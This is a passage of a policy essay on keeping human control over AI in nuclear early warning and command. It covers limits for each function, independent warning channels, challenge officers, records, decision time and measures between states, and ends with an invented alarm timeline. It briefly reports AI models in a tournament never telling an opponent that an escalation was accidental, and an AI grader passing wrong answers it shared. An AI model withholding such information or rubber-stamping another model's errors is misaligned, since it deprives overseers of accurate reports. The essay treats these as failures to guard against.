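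Governments that break such a promise also risk exposure by their own people, though exposure can take years, as it did with Perimeter.

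## What would keep human control effective in a crisis?

People are more likely to keep control in a nuclear crisis if their government has decided in advance what AI may do, who checks it and how long the leader can safely wait before acting. This waiting time probably matters most, and it depends more on weapons and war plans than on software. The other safeguards cost little compared with nuclear forces, but nobody has tested most of them in conditions close to a real alarm. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project, which aims to develop such measures and test them in tabletop exercises, describes the recommendations so far as "tentative and scattershot".

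### Limits for each function

A rule about "AI in nuclear command" is too vague to check, because AI could do anything from scheduling repairs to recommending a strike. Austin Long, a former strategic stability official on the US Joint Staff, assesses the functions separately in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He sees little risk in using AI for maintenance, logistics or finding a working route for a message, and he rates planning as fairly safe. He considers advice to the president riskier, places AI that redesigns a nuclear attack while it is under way near the risky end, and rates a machine that decides alone as the most dangerous.

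These ratings are one expert's judgement, and events have already tested one. In Long's view, machine learning might help prevent targeting mistakes such as the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Less than three weeks after the meeting he wrote for, American missiles hit the school in Minab, which Maven had listed under an outdated label.

Separate limits mainly guard against software gradually taking on more important work. A government could put the president's black book on a tablet, add links to databases, let the software suggest information the president might want, and finally let it recommend a response. Because no single step looks dramatic, the Federation proposes that no tool should move to a riskier function without a new review, new tests and new permission. Auditors could check this if each agency kept a list of its AI systems, the data each may read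 and the people who may receive its output.

Such limits cause delays and arguments about definitions. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) wants to keep AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans. But American analysts already use machine learning to sort the satellite images used to prepare those plans, so the rule would have to specify where selection begins.

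### Warning channels with separate data and models

In the earlier example, running satellite and radar data through one program cut the chance that a double alarm was real from 91% to 9%. Separate programs and staff would prevent this. The United States already compares two physically different sources, but the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* concludes that China probably lacks this safeguard. It adds that Chinese interest in merging sensor data, and optimism that AI can recognise false alarms, could undermine such comparisons.

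Buying the two programs from different companies may not make them independent. In one dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring whether models fail together instead of counting suppliers. Warning staff could test this by feeding corrupted satellite data into one channel and checking that the other channel's estimate stays the same. They could also count how often both channels raise a false alarm together, which should happen about once in a million checks if the channels are independent and have the earlier example's error rates.

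Requiring both channels to agree raises the chance of missing an attack. If each channel detects 99% of attacks, both will detect only about 98%, so the share missed rises from 1% to about 2%. A merged system might also detect a faint signal that neither channel would report alone. A reasonable compromise is to wake the president if either channel reports an attack, but require both to report it before anyone calls it confirmed.

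### Showing doubt and disagreement

The data in a missile alarm are usually vague, uncertain and incomplete, according to bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*. A single figure such as 91% hides this. A better display would also show the range of estimates, how likely an attack was assumed to be before the alarm, the evidence still to come and any disagreement among staff. It would keep the forecast separate from any recommended response.

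Robert Peters argues in a Heritage Foundation commentary that AI should have a limited but important role. He imagines a model that predicts how China would react if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. Its output is a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Peters argues that if models can predict such reactions better than people, it is irresponsible not to use them. He would still leave the choice of action and targets to people.

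This is a good argument if the condition holds, and even a rough number may be more useful than the "fair chance" that the Joint Chiefs gave Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs. But it is hard to check whether the number is right. If the true chance of a nuclear response were 24% rather than the model's total of 12%, it would take about 70 such strikes to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, and there has never been one. Staff can still vary the model, the wording and the assumptions. If the estimates then range from 3% to 30%, the commander needs to see that range, because it could easily change the decision.

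New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that AI could help a president compare the military and civilian effects of several options more carefully than is now possible in a few minutes. It may help, but a president would also need time to read about the uncertainty in the estimates, and a hurried president could pick whichever end of an estimated range supports a decision already made. Nobody seems to have tested whether leaders in a simulated alarm choose better when they see a range.

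### An official who argues against the AI

A government could assign an officer on every shift to challenge the AI's assessment, so that the president does not hear the same unchecked mistake from several people. The officer would write down an estimate from the raw data before seeing the AI's figure. On the call with the president, the officer would have one minute to give the best innocent explanation for the data and say what evidence could settle the question. A War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical missile-warning sergeant who works in much this way, checking each alert against the sensor's settings and raw output.

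Shanahan recommends rigorous red teaming, in which people deliberately look for a system's failures, but mostly before a crisis. There is little evidence that it would work during an alarm. Llewellyn Thompson's disagreement with Kennedy in 1962 was valuable because he knew Khrushchev, not because somebody had told him to disagree. Leaders may also stop listening to a person who objects every time, so an officer assigned to check the AI should be free to agree with it. The check would take up a scarce minute, and the officer could persuade a president to dismiss a real warning.

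A second AI would be a cheaper way to challenge the first one's advice, but perhaps a poor one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when one model graded others, it tended to mark wrong answers as correct if it made the same mistakes itself.

### Practice with a faulty system, and with none

The experiments with cadets and with Tao's imaginary crisis give some support to training people on cases where AI is wrong, as long as the course also includes cases where it is right and the visible evidence is misleading. The mix is hard to choose. If a system makes one mistake in 1,000 alarms, most officers would never see one in realistic training, but if trainers make it fail half the time, officers may ignore it in a real crisis. Trainers should at least tell officers how the system's performance in the exercise differs from its normal performance.

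The Federation's participants also wanted to evaluate the whole team of people and AI, not just the model. Suppose the AI assesses 95 of 100 simulated alarms correctly. If the team gets only 90 right, the officers are overruling some of the AI's correct assessments. If the team gets 95 right and makes the same five mistakes as the AI, the officers are not correcting any of its errors. Such tests need a lot of simulator time from crews who also have to stand watch.

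Exercises without AI can help staff keep the skills to work without it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that people who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. The software might also be unavailable when they need it. Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022) point out in *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* that some technologies would disappear during a conflict because the enemy destroys them or because they work only once. In an exercise, a commander could switch off the AI without notice and see whether staff still finish their assessment in time. The government would have to keep paying staff who can do the same work as the software.

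People also need practice in deciding who is responsible for the tools. The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which confusion grew as the organisers gave AI a larger role in the decisions. Industry participants expected officials to know how to use the tools, while officials replied that industry had the experts. This is only an anecdote, but it is much better to have this disagreement in an exercise than during an alarm.

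### Records of what the leader saw

A leader may not know that AI shaped a briefing, and investigators may be unable to find out afterwards. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend logs of the AI's work and a named, accountable person whenever AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They note that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only advises. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days in June 2026 to update the directive, so this gap may have narrowed.

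For a nuclear briefing, the record should include each screen the leader saw and when, the model's version, the request that staff typed and any options that people or software removed. Investigators could learn a great deal from such records after false alarms like those that prompted the American threat conferences of 1979 and 1980. But the archive would be a valuable target for spies, and officials may speak less frankly if they know a system is recording them. Records also come too late to correct the decision itself, so a label on each AI-written passage would help more during the crisis.

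### Time to decide

If a president has six minutes to respond to an alarm, software that finishes its analysis two minutes sooner extends that to eight. A president who does not plan to launch before nuclear weapons explode has hours to respond, and will usually know within half an hour whether the attack was real.

To let leaders wait before retaliating, planners would have to write options that still work after an attack has destroyed the silo missiles, keep enough submarines at sea and rehearse waiting. A government could stop relying on launch on warning while keeping the ability to do it. Kimball goes further and wants nuclear states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation.

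In most of the known false alarms, people discovered the mistake within minutes, so even a short delay would have helped. Some participants at the Federation's roundtable thought slow diplomatic and human channels could calm a crisis, and Durkalec and colleagues expect leaders to deliberate more when they have more time. Force posture also matters because it can change the losses that determine the threshold, which a better sensor would not do. In the earlier example, losses of 60 from a mistaken launch and 50 from waiting out a real attack gave a threshold of 55%. If submarines and a clear line of succession reduced the loss from waiting to 10, the threshold would rise to 60 / (60 + 10), or 86%.

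The military objection to waiting is that a country may lose its silo missiles, its leaders and its means of giving orders. An enemy who expected this outcome might be more willing to attack. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, explain that states worried about AI finding their forces may adopt launch on warning to preserve deterrence. They also see signs that states with such postures are holding to them more firmly.

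For a country with secure submarines, the more serious part of the objection is the danger to its leaders. Long notes that the United States has at various times arranged for a successor to take over or given commanders advance authority to launch. Both make waiting safer, but a commander who is cut off from the capital may launch on poor information. The Soviet Union, which lacked both a clear line of succession and trust between civilians and officers, built Perimeter instead. A state with vulnerable forces and no trusted successor would take a real risk by waiting, and displays and training would not remove that risk.

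### Measures between states

States that promise human control do not agree on what a nuclear command system (NC3) includes. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to software and technical systems, while the American definition includes decision-making and planning. Russia has moved closer to the other powers since 2025, and told the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in May 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. Pakistan has endorsed a 2024 summit document that covers both informing and executing a nuclear decision. But as of July 2026, the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to put human control into practice.

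A shared glossary could start with specific tasks, for example by listing what an officer must examine before confirming a missile warning. It would cost little to produce, but some officials from states without nuclear weapons worry that discussing human control makes a human decision to use these weapons seem legitimate.

Notifying the other side of incidents would address a failure from Payne's tournament, where no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident. Su and colleagues suggest building on the Soviet–American agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989). They also propose hotlines for incidents involving AI, which they think could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. If a software fault sent state A's bombers into the air, A could call state B at once, explain the fault and say when the bombers would land. B might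 not believe the call, since A could be lying, but it would have more reason to if it could then watch the bombers return.

The message must also reach the right people, which Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch failed to do. The Institute for Security and Technology promotes a crisis communication initiative called CATALINK and reports growing support for such tools despite the failure of the 2026 treaty conference. States could test a communication line every week by sending a message to the warning centre and timing the reply.

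Talks on AI in early warning could begin with types of failure instead of secret software. Each side might describe how it checks for corrupted data or whether separate staff read its radar. Kimball proposes that nuclear states regularly report the AI tools they use, and their safeguards, to a standing group of experts. Governments would probably leave out their worst weaknesses, but even a partial report would give other states something specific to ask about.

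### If nobody can verify the software

A treaty limiting the software in warning centres is unpromising because a rival could secretly ignore it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* acknowledges that states may have no way to verify that others keep humans in control.

This problem matters much less for safeguards that protect the country adopting them. Separate warning channels make A less likely to launch by mistake, even if B lacks them or doesn't believe that A has them. A would be worse off with them only if the delay they add left it badly exposed, which is another reason to have secure forces first.

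Some limits are also easier to inspect than others. Kimball wants AI used for early warning to have no physical connection to launch authority. Inspectors could look for a forbidden cable more easily than for a forbidden line of code. They could still miss a hidden connection, though, and an officer could type in whatever the AI recommended. A rival can see part of a country's posture, such as whether its submarines leave port, but not its orders. Inside a country, auditors with security clearances could insert a false missile track into an exercise to see whether anyone objects.

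### One alarm, minute by minute

In this invented alarm, A and B are still arguing over the strait. A has adopted these safeguards and does not plan to launch on warning. The AI and the warning officer both start from a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack. The AI uses the new sensor software's peacetime error rate and calculates a 91% chance of an attack. The officer doubts that this rate would hold in a crisis, so uses the older rate and gets 50%.

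| Time after the suspected launch | What happens | How people can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Satellites report eight missiles | The warning officer checks the raw images, writes down 50% and only then sees the AI's 91% |
| 4 minutes | The president joins the call and sees both estimates | The president can ask why they differ. The challenging officer suggests sunlight on clouds and says radar should see any missiles by minute ten |
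| 6 minutes | Staff present the options and mark those the AI drafted. The list must include waiting and calling B | The president can reject the list, ask for another option or wait |
| 10 minutes | Separate staff read the radar data and see nothing | The commander can downgrade the warning |
| 30 minutes | Nothing explodes | A can tell B about the false alarm, and investigators can begin with the records |

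If the radar detects 99% of attacks and its errors are independent, finding nothing lowers the officer's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to about 1% and the AI's from 91% to about 9%. A president who waits until minute ten for this result does not have to know which estimate was right at minute four, because both are now far too low to justify a launch.

If the radar had also detected missiles, an attack would have been almost certain. The president could still wait for reports of nuclear explosions. US Strategic Command has a set procedure for such reports, according to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534 16 Missile EW and NC3*. By then A might have lost its silo missiles, a risk that comes with its posture.

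The same questions would have been useful weeks earlier, because no alarm procedure can correct a false belief about B that everyone on the call already shares. An officer assigned to challenge the AI could have asked early on whether B was really moving more launchers or A was just photographing them more often.

The hardest case is a president who hears both estimates at minute four and orders a launch anyway. If A follows American rules, the officers on the call can point out that the radar result is six minutes away and ask the president to reconsider. They can refuse the order if they judge it illegal, but they cannot veto a legal one. The missile crews would receive only a short coded message, with no mention of the 50%, the silent radar or the argument on the call.
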